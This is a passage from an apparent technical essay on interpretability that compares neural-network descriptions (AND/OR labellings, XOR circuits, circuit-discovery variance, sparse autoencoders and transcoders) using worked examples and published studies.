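The right choice of W depends on how someone will use the description. A developer who plans to delete part of a network needs to know the outputs after that deletion. A safety team that wants to monitor a model's internal state needs W to include intermediate values. Physicists and philosophers face the same kind of choice. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) objects that Weatherall's comparison of fields with potentials treats agreement about the dynamics as enough for empirical equivalence, and so seems to ignore significant empirical content. Leaving interventions out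 of W is especially hard to justify for networks, because researchers perform them every day.

### AND or OR

A single neuron provides the closest parallel to the swap of electric and magnetic fields. Suppose it computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is either 0 (low) or 1 (high). Its output is then high only when both inputs are high. The neuron computes AND if "high" means true, but OR if "high" means false for both the inputs and the output, because the output is then true whenever at least one input is true. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) give the same example in *The indeterminacy of computation*, using an electronic gate where low is 0.2 to 0.7 volts and high is 1.0 to 1.5 volts.

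The two descriptions fit together because of a law of logic named after Augustus De Morgan:

not (a and b) = (not a) or (not b).

A clerk who approves an application only if it has a signature and a photograph can also be described as rejecting it if the signature or the photograph is missing. The dictionary between the two descriptions swaps AND with OR and true with false. The last three columns of the table show what each description predicts for the neuron.

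| Inputs | Neuron | AND, high = true | OR, high = false | OR, high = true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | low | low |
| low, high | low | low | low | high (wrong) |
| high, low | low | low | low | high (wrong) |
| high, high | high | high | high | high |

With the dictionary swapped, the OR description is right on every input. If we keep reading "high" as true, it is wrong on two of the four inputs, because it then means that the clerk approves any application with a signature or a photograph.

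Exchanging true and false corresponds to the duality map D, and reading "high" as false corresponds to Weatherall's dual reading, Ẽ. The parallel isn't perfect, because fixing the reading has a stronger effect here. For fields, it rules out D but leaves the identity map. Here, the OR description in the last column yields a different list of four predictions from the AND description, so no dictionary can make the two descriptions equivalent.

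The exchange leaves some functions unchanged. If we exchange true and false in the table for "not", we get the same table. Fresco and colleagues call such functions self-dual. Only four of the sixteen functions of two true-or-false inputs are self-dual, and each of them copies or negates one input. The three-step algorithm's comparison isn't self-dual, because the exchange turns "same" into "different".

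Researchers disagree about how much the choice between AND and OR matters. Fresco and colleagues hold that, because neither labelling of the gate is privileged, it is indeterminate which function the gate computes. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, also describe cases where no fact settles which of several functions a physical system computes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) separates an observer's labels from the system's causal organisation. Observers may label a hidden activation differently without changing its effect on later activations. Méloux and colleagues ignore exchanges of 0 and 1 when counting explanations, to avoid trivial over-counting.

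None of these positions implies that the neuron would behave differently under another label, so the choice of label doesn't affect prediction as long as each description comes with its mapping. Reporting only that "this neuron computes OR" can mislead. A developer who assumes that high means true will expect one high input to switch the neuron on, which is wrong if the report took low to mean true.

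Interchange interventions can't reveal the right labels for a neuron in the middle of a network. The researcher copies an activation from one run to another without deciding whether it means true or false. The definition of interchange intervention accuracy uses the mapping of an inner variable only to pick out the neurons. If we exchange true and false for that variable and adjust the steps of the algorithm before and after it, the score stays the same. The labels do matter when a researcher sets the neuron directly to "true", because the researcher has to know which activation means true.

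Fresco and colleagues consider the weaker explanation that the gate computes "either AND or OR". It still predicts the gate's behaviour, but they regard it as less informative than either hypothesis alone, and recommend looking at neighbouring structures for evidence that favours one. In a language model, the natural places to look are the input and output. If the inputs come from text about signatures and photographs and the output is the word "approved", ordinary English determines what they mean. We can't decide that "approved" means "rejected" to make a description fit, just as we can't change how electrons respond to a magnetic field. We have more freedom to assign meanings inside the network, and anyone describing it has to state the choices they made.

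### From a failed test to a conclusion

Weatherall's argument about D now has a counterpart for networks. Suppose someone claims that two descriptions of a network are interchangeable.

1. W contains certain results, which may include outputs, outputs after interventions, and intermediate values.
2. Each description has its own mapping, and hence its own reading, before anyone compares them.
3. The dictionary t translates the first description into the second.
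4. For at least one statement d of the first description, the translated statement yields a different prediction. Hence E₂(t(d)) ≠ E₁(d).
5. A dictionary makes two descriptions interchangeable only if it preserves every prediction in W.

So t does not make the descriptions interchangeable with respect to W. Showing that they aren't interchangeable at all also requires ruling out every other acceptable dictionary. The lists of predictions do this for AND and OR when "high" means true in both.

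A defender can respond by removing the troublesome result from W. This is legitimate, but it weakens the claim. Someone who drops interventions can still say that the two descriptions predict the same answers, but can no longer say that they predict the same effect from deleting the same neurons.

Changing the second premise is riskier. An author may have left out a mapping by accident, and supplying it can show that an apparent disagreement was only about words, as with AND and OR. But Weatherall's warning about arbitrary reinterpretation applies to a mapping chosen after the results are in. The warning matters more for networks than for theories because, as Geiger and colleagues report, almost any network implements almost any algorithm if there are no limits on the mapping. Barez and colleagues describe a recent call for interpretability researchers to make falsifiable claims. A claim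 of equivalence meets that standard only if researchers settle the mappings and W beforehand.

The remaining option is to relax the fifth premise and require only that the predictions correspond, as De Haro does with van Fraassen's test. The OR description would then pass even with "high" read as true, because exchanging low and high turns its predictions into those of the AND description. That standard may be enough for someone who studies the structure of logical functions, but it is no use to a developer who needs to know whether the neuron will be high or low.

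### Two situations or one network

The field swap relates two different situations. The plates and the coil can sit on the same bench, and a physicist can describe each correctly. Two descriptions of a network concern one thing, so if they predict different results for the same run, at least one is wrong. After a failed test, researchers can do the experiment and discard any description that turns out to be wrong. The plates and the coil are more like two separate networks, one with a neuron that is high only when both inputs are high and another with a neuron that is high when either is.

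But two descriptions can both be correct and still not be interchangeable, because one may give no prediction where the other does. *Causal Abstraction* mentions a computer that can be described by the bits in its memory or by the assembly code it runs. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the code leaves out details of the hardware, and no dictionary can recover them from the code. For the same reason, the three-step algorithm isn't interchangeable with a full list of a network's weights.

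We can also find out more about networks than about fields. The dispute about theories with no instrument outside them doesn't arise for a trained network, because its users and the researchers who study it are always outside it. Geiger and colleagues observe that our access to such systems is limited only by the computing power our tools require. When two descriptions differ about an activation, a researcher can usually check its value.

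A swap copies only activations that occur on some real input, but it can combine them in ways that no real input does. If two descriptions differ only in their predictions for such combinations, the difference may have no bearing on what the network does in normal use. It still matters to a developer who plans to edit the network, because an edit may create such a combination.

Weatherall's condition is also an exact equation, but most descriptions of large networks are only approximate. *Causal Abstraction* replaces the equation with a score. To calculate it, a researcher chooses how to measure the distance between predicted and actual results, how often to try each intervention, and how to summarise the distances, for instance by averaging them. In one example, an algorithm rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. Its answer is ten less than the true sum, rounded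 down in the same way, whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens 45 times in 100, so the average error is 4.5.

An approximate description may even be preferable to an exact one. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An exact description must include this exception in the algorithm, while a simpler one leaves the algorithm unchanged and counts the exception as an error. The two descriptions differ on inputs that contain that pair, so they fail the strict test, but the simpler one may be more useful for predicting the network's behavior on new inputs.

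Two approximate descriptions of a network can have the same score but make different predictions. Suppose the network answers yes or no, and each description predicts its answer correctly on 95% of the tests. The descriptions agree on every test if they are wrong on the same 5%, but disagree on 10% of the tests if their errors never overlap. We have to compare their predictions case by case to find out how much they agree.

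## Circuits that match the outputs and disagree about the mechanism

### Two ways to build XOR

The function XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An engineer can build it from simpler parts in at least two ways:

first design: (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

second design: (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

Each design computes two intermediate values and then combines them.

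| x₁, x₂ | First design: x₁ OR x₂ | First design: x₁ AND x₂ | Second design: x₁ AND NOT x₂ | Second design: x₂ AND NOT x₁ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first design, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair of intermediate values, so later steps can't depend on which input was on. The second design keeps those two inputs apart but merges (0, 0) with (1, 1), which the first design distinguishes. No dictionary can translate either design's inner states into the other's, because the first design's pair 1, 0 would need two different translations, as would the second design's pair 0, 0.

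Exchanging true and false, which linked AND with OR, doesn't link the two XOR designs. Relabelling gives each state one new name, so it can't separate two inputs that share a state. The designs are therefore not duals. They fail Weatherall's test in the opposite way from the swap of fields. The duality map D pairs the solutions perfectly but changes what an electron does, whereas the XOR designs give the same output for every input but their inner states can't be paired.

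Both designs contain x₁ and x₂, and we can define every intermediate value from those, much as we can define ≤ from <. But these definitions can fail when somebody intervenes, because an intervention can change an intermediate value while leaving the inputs alone. The defined term then keeps its old value, although the part it was supposed to describe has changed.

Both designs can even fit the same two neurons on all four inputs. Suppose the first neuron has activations 0, 1, 2, 1 and the second has 1, 0, 1, 2, in the order of the table. One researcher counts the first neuron as on at 1 or above and the second as on only at 2, which gives the OR and AND columns. Another counts the first neuron as on only at 2 and the second as on only at 0, which gives the columns of the second design.

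What the next layer does with these activations can decide between them. Call the activations h₁ and h₂, and suppose the network answers 1 whenever

max(0, h₁ − 1) + max(0, 1 − h₂)

is above zero. We now copy the first neuron's activation from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (0, 0). The first researcher expects the answer to change to 1, because OR is now 1 and AND is still 0. The second expects it to stay at 0, and it does, since both activations are now 1 and the sum is zero. Over all 16 choices of base and source, the second researcher predicts the result of swapping this neuron correctly every time, and the first does so 10 times.

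### Counting every explanation of a small network

To find out how common such alternatives are, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, using networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One strategy was to find every circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then every consistent way to interpret that circuit's neurons as logic gates. For XOR they found 85 circuits with no errors and an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total, not counting relabellings that only swap true and false.

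Their other strategy started from an algorithm and looked for parts of the network that might be running it. With two candidate algorithms for XOR, they found 159 minimal mappings, meaning ones that used no unnecessary neurons, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Swapping activations distinguished between the two researchers' accounts in the example above, but evidently it doesn't always narrow the possible accounts to one.

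The number of explanations grew steeply with network size. Training one network on several functions at once tended to lower the number, but more than one explanation remained. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple circuits in a larger network they trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

Testing more inputs doesn't necessarily narrow the list either. *How far can observation take us* examines an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Its inputs and outputs were not enough to identify a single subcircuit, even when the inputs were well outside the training range.

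But we can't conclude that the first network contains 85 mechanisms, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a working circuit gives another working circuit. The 2026 workshop paper *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* studies when equivalent circuits arise in small networks of this kind. Wider hidden layers led to many more of them, while training methods that encourage sparse connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but more redundant circuits. A long list of circuits can therefore describe a single pathway many times, and we need a further test to tell whether it does.

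### Two analysts, one language model

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can vary the method and see how the explanation changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on indirect object identification, a task that uses sentences like the one about John and Mary.

Anyone looking for a circuit must choose, among other things, how to score the connections, what to put in place of a deleted activation, how to measure success, and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published implementations and fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations of options. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned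 each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement about how many of the model's components it involves and whether they lie mainly in early, middle or late layers.

Two of these statements picked at random differ 73.2% of the time. The most common (41.1% of the total) is that many components, mainly in early layers, produce the behaviour. The second most common (28.5%) is that a few components, mainly in late layers, produce it. For the median pair of circuits, 4% of the connections found in either circuit are in both.

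Standardising the most influential choice, the measure of success, still leaves 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Circuit size matters more. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections of matching sizes. So the search picks up something about the model, but two competent analysts who settled on the same size would still disagree in more than a quarter of cases.

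Whether the early-layer and late-layer statements contradict each other, as Mahale believes, depends on how we read them. If each statement is about where the behaviour takes place, at most one is right. But information about the names has to pass through the early layers to reach the late ones, so a circuit with most of its parts in early layers need not imply that late layers are unimportant. The wording doesn't make clear which reading is intended, which is a problem for statements that other people are meant to rely on.

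*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) likewise obtained many different circuits for this task in GPT-2 small by varying several settings at once. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) recommends that researchers always specify which circuit they are reporting, the pruning threshold, and the level at which they compare circuits.

### Filing a circuit with a regulator

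Mahale designed the statements to resemble what a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Under *Annex IV*, this documentation must cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the system's outputs. The annex does not mention circuits or any other interpretability method, so a provider could meet these requirements without using one.

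The requirements also do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

But a provider might well want to support its documentation with a circuit, and Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when that is acceptable. Let π* be the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common statement, and let α be the share of disagreement that an assessor will tolerate. The provider may file a claim only if

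π* ≥ 1 − α.

Even a lenient α of 0.2 would require at least 80% of the analyses to agree, but in GPT-2 small only 41.1% did. If a provider filed the early-layer statement based on a single analysis, a second analyst using other reasonable settings would probably reach a different conclusion, and the assessor could not tell this from the file.

The rule's weakness is that circuits can agree for trivial reasons. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced a single statement, but random sets of that size also produced only one, because each touches every component. A provider could pass the test by choosing a statement so coarse that it would hold for almost any circuit. An assessor would also need to compare the circuits with random ones, which Mahale did but did not include in the rule.

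All these percentages come from one model and one task. When the paper appeared, Mahale had planned a replication on a second model but not yet run it, and says it is hard to predict how larger models would affect the disagreement. The results show that circuit evidence can be too unstable to file, and provide a way to check, but they don't establish how unstable it would be for a system that the Act covers.

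### One computation behind many circuits

Makou and colleagues give the main reason to think that differences between circuits may not matter. They studied five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on a copying task. The prompt contains six words, then some unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and the model has to supply the sixth. They tested words from four frequency bands in the models' training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, making 75 in all.

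The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the connections found for only one frequency band also helped with the others, which is evidence against a specialised mechanism for each band. Makou and colleagues tested this by adding those connections to the ones that appear in every condition. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. An equal number of random connections raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands ranged from 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

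They also checked that such a test could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule required the model to copy from the prompt, and the other required it to recall an answer memorised in training. In six models, deleting parts confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components. In those models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

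However, the two rules in this check give different answers, so we would expect a circuit for one to fail on the other. The XOR designs are a harder case because they are two mechanisms for the same function. If a network contained both, a circuit for either would work on every input, and the transfer test would not distinguish them. Good transfer shows that a circuit is not specialised to one kind of input, but not that two circuits work in the same way.

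The overlap between the circuits is better evidence for a single mechanism. In the four larger models, the connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictly universal core and the full circuits. The universal core also contains many of the attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to copying. When Makou and colleagues deleted any one of the 75 circuits, accuracy fell to zero or very nearly zero. A second route that shared no connections with the deleted circuit would have survived.

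Their interchange interventions are less informative about this. In the four larger models, they copied the residual stream between runs with rarer and more common words, and the answer followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. But they did this in the whole model, not in the extracted circuits, and the figure comes from the layer where the swap worked best, which was usually near the end. By then the activations may already contain the answer, in which case copying all of them would transfer it however the model had computed it.

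Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits can't all implement the same computation, because they succeed on different examples. Any two circuits both succeed or both fail on about 60% of examples, but circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree nearly as often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.015.

The number makes this reply look stronger than it is. If two circuits are each right on 95% of examples and their mistakes are unrelated, they still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples, with a kappa of zero. Something similar may be true of the circuits in the Pythia models. In the four larger models their average accuracy is between 88% and 96%, so with unrelated mistakes they would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples. Makou and colleagues report 78% to 93%. The low kappa therefore doesn't distinguish the two studies as sharply as Mahale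 claims, and the high agreement in the Pythia models adds little to the case for a shared mechanism.

The quality of the circuits is a bigger difference. A third of those in Mahale's study have only ten connections, and average accuracy falls as low as 51% at some sizes. A circuit that poor doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, so how it differs from other circuits is weak evidence about whether good circuits share a mechanism. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovers at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

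A more serious difficulty is that Chen and colleagues, who searched deliberately for circuits that differ, found ones that perform well but have very little structure in common. One has only three connections, none of which is individually indispensable. Some behaviours probably depend on a shared core and others don't, in which case we can't infer from the copying task that two circuits for another task are the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues also limit their own claim, since they compared connections between components and did not test whether the same component does different things for different words.

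### Whether prediction and control are enough

A pragmatist, who only needs an explanation to support prediction or control, can reply that none of this matters much. An engineer who can get the desired behaviour from either of two circuits doesn't need to know which is the real one. The pragmatist includes in W only the results that matter for the job, and accepts any description that predicts them.

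*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides a good test of how far this goes. The experiments used two-step questions. In one, the model has to get from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and copied in their activations from a run on the first step alone. This usually made the model give the first step's answer, such as Simba instead of Scar, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group, in three language models from different families.

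The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across the three models, the full group made the model prefer the wrong answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the same effect alone. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident in the right answer, although Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the data.

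The pragmatic reply is correct for someone who wants to make the model answer "Simba", because any sufficient subset will do. It is less helpful to someone who wants to stop the model from ever being pushed into that answer. They need to know about every sufficient subset, since protecting one leaves the others available.

We can also control a model without learning much about how it works. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing the same neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from a question about another capital, almost nothing changed, because these neurons have nearly the same activations whatever the question is. The answer depends on them, but there is no evidence that they carry information about Paris or any other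 city. A description that calls them "the Paris neurons" correctly predicts the effect of zeroing them, but not the effect of replacing their activations. So when we say that a description supports control, we have to specify which interventions we mean.

Even prediction and control may require more than one circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits, and argues that no single circuit could explain and control a model's behaviour on a task that people can phrase in countless ways. In Yavuz's experiments, the groups carried over to rephrased versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions of the same type.

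The two researchers' descriptions of the XOR neurons both predict every ordinary output correctly, so a pragmatist who only cares about those outputs can use either one. The difference matters to someone who edits the network. Suppose a developer wants the network never to output 1, and deletes the first neuron by setting its activation to 0. According to the first design, this should work, because OR is now always 0. According to the second, the network will still output 1 when only x₂ is on. The second prediction is right, so a developer who relied on the first would remove only half of the behaviour while believing that all of it was gone.

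## Feature decompositions of the same activations

The two researchers who disagreed about the XOR neurons agreed on which two neurons to describe. Anyone who describes a network by its features must also choose which directions to describe, because a feature can be any direction in the activations.

### Turning the axes

Suppose a layer holds two activations, h = (3, 1), and the next step adds them, so the output is h₁ + h₂ = 4. Now turn the axes by 45°. The new features are

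u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 ≈ 2.83,  v = (h₂ − h₁)/√2 ≈ −1.41,

and the output is √2 × u = 4. In these terms u carries the whole output and v contributes nothing. In the original terms h₁ contributes 3 and h₂ contributes 1.

Deleting "feature 1" by setting it to zero lowers the output to 1 if the feature is h₁ and to 0 if it is u. These results are consistent because the two deletions are different operations on the same vector.

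| Operation | (h₁, h₂) afterwards | (u, v) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 1) | (2.83, −1.41) | 4 |
| delete h₁ | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| delete h₂ | (3, 0) | (2.12, −2.12) | 3 |
| delete u | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | 0 |
| delete v | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) | 4 |

Both descriptions give the same output in every row if we translate the change along with the vector, as with the pair of neurons whose axes were rotated by 20°. Deleting h₁, for example, means replacing both u and v with half their sum. The dictionary therefore meets both of Weatherall's conditions, even if W contains the result of every possible intervention on h.

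But the dictionary doesn't preserve the number of features that carry the output, each one's share, or which operations count as deleting a single feature. One researcher can report that the output depends on two features and another that it depends on one, and both can be right. As with the neuron that computes either AND or OR, problems arise when someone repeats either claim without stating the reading it depends on.

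### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

Any choice of axes describes the vector equally well, so researchers need another reason to choose, usually sparsity. If most inputs produced activations such as (2, 2) or (5, 5), one number along u would describe each activation, whereas the original axes would need two. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions that allow such short descriptions.

In its simplest form, it computes the amounts z from the activations and then rebuilds the activations from z:

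z = max(0, Wh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how heavily activity counts against the result. Each column of D has a fixed length of 1. Without this rule, training could halve every zᵢ and double every column, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. In a popular variant, TopK, there is no penalty. The autoencoder keeps the k largest amounts for each input and sets the rest to zero.

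Neither version necessarily produces a unique answer. The order of the features is unimportant, but other differences may matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one.

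The penalty favours the combinations. Suppose the directions for blue and square are at right angles and the network adds one unit of each. Two separate features reconstruct the activation perfectly with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. If every blue object in the data were a square, even a different penalty might not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, when two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

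### Larger autoencoders and broken-up features

Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from the larger autoencoders into the smaller ones.

Some of the added features improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed. A feature for the phrase "make sure" appeared in the autoencoder with 1,536 features but had no close counterpart in the one with 768. Other added features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already represented.

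To test whether features can be divided, a further autoencoder was trained on the 49,152 directions found by one of the larger autoencoders. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked that feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

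The evidence that smaller autoencoders are incomplete seems solid, but the evidence that features can be divided is weaker, since the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. A more basic problem is that being able to break up a direction doesn't show that the network builds it from those parts. We can write u as a combination of h₁ and h₂, but we can equally write h₁ as a combination of u and v. The experiment does show that finding a feature as a single unit in one autoencoder is no evidence that it is a single unit in the network.

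### Same data, different starting point

Training an autoencoder starts from random values, and the loss has many local minima, so two runs can learn different features even when everything else is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how often this happens by training two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens (pieces of text) in the same order.

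Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature with one from the other run, using an algorithm that maximized the pairs' overall similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They paired the features twice, once by the directions the autoencoder reads from and once by those it writes to. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

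The two runs shared only 42% of their features. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

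A cosine of 0.7 is also a looser standard than it sounds. In the example, the axes u and v are at 45° to h₁ and h₂, so each pair has a cosine of 0.707 and would count as shared. Yet deleting h₁ leaves an output of 1, while deleting u leaves an output of 0. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles, a cosine of 0.7 is strong evidence that two features are related, but not that deleting them has the same effect.

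### Stable planes and unstable axes

A feature that does not reappear across training runs might be noise, or it might be one of many possible axes for a subspace that appears in every run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting values, and counted how often each feature of one run had a close match in the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

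The unstable features had little effect individually. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Together they spanned largely the same space from run to run, although their individual directions changed.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial activations built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the directions lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run learned different axes for the plane. This is a learned version of the rotation example, and it suggests that two runs can learn the same plane but entirely different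 features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

More training stabilizes features only up to a point. In their main setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Other researchers have tried to make features more consistent by tying them to examples in the data, imposing an order on them, or training on text the model itself produced. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

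Consistency between runs is desirable, but it can arise for reasons unrelated to the network. Two runs with identical starting values and data, for example, would agree perfectly. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same starting seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that this explains some earlier reports of features matching across layers. Consistency also depends on the method. The simple version with the penalty had almost no unstable features in GPT-2, but at similar sparsity it explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

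However, inconsistency across runs can reveal a problem that readable labels don't show. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, an automated system still found plausible descriptions for many features, but few features were stable across runs.

Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations about equally well and still share few features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million activations, but only 2% of the features matched the reference by the 0.7 standard. The share rose to 17% with 25 million activations and 29% with 50 million. In one moderately similar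 pair from another type of autoencoder, the feature from the autoencoder trained on less data responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, both autoencoders would learn the same features. The proof assumes that the best solution is unique apart from the order of its features, which the colours and shapes, and the directions in a shared plane, give reason to doubt. It also assumes that training finds this solution, which the local minima give reason to doubt.

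### Imitating a layer

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network. A *transcoder* takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, also using only a few active features at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders do at least as well as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Transcoders also make circuits easier to trace, because a researcher can follow a feature through the MLP without dealing with the MLP's nonlinear steps.

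In an informal note from Anthropic, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) explains that features which only describe activations can be awkward to work with but won't mislead us about what the activations contain. A transcoder is meant to show how the layer computes its output from its input, and it can be wrong about this even when its outputs are right, because it can compute them differently from the layer.

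In Olah's toy model, a transcoder is trained to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. When the training inputs are varied, the transcoder learns the right mechanism, which uses two features for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. Olah then repeated the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) many times in the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected p and produced the whole output for it, although the layer treats p like any other input. This reduced activity, because p activated one feature instead of three.

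A simpler version, with three inputs and no negative values, shows what goes wrong. The true layer then returns its input unchanged. Suppose that in the training data either only one input is above zero or all three are 1, and that the transcoder has the features

f₁ = max(0, x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), with f₂ and f₃ built in the same way,

m = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2).

The transcoder's outputs are f₁ + m, f₂ + m and f₃ + m. Only f₁ is active for (0.6, 0, 0), and only m is active for (1, 1, 1). Both outputs are correct, and the transcoder makes no errors on the training data. But if we set the first input of (1, 1, 1) to 0, the true layer returns (0, 1, 1) and the transcoder returns (0, 0.5, 0.5). Someone who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first input contributes to the second and third outputs.

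The *Jacobian* of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah found that penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's removed the memorised feature from the toy model but left some of the other features slightly rotated. Olah doesn't think a perfect match would be the right goal in a real model, where neurons that serve several features at once add small side effects to the Jacobian. Olah asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

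A single-layer transcoder can't depart far from the network's computation, since it has to give the right result before the next layer begins. *Cross-layer transcoders* have more freedom, because a feature that reads from one layer can write directly to all the later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small network of logical operations whose true mechanism is known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the same outputs through different intermediate steps, as with the two XOR designs.

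On real models, even the outputs agree only some of the time. Barez and colleagues report that when cross-layer transcoders replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the model's most likely next word stayed the same for only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for a chosen prompt by fixing the attention patterns in advance and correcting the transcoder's errors. These steps guarantee the match, so it is no evidence that the transcoder has the right mechanism.

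### Splitting the weights

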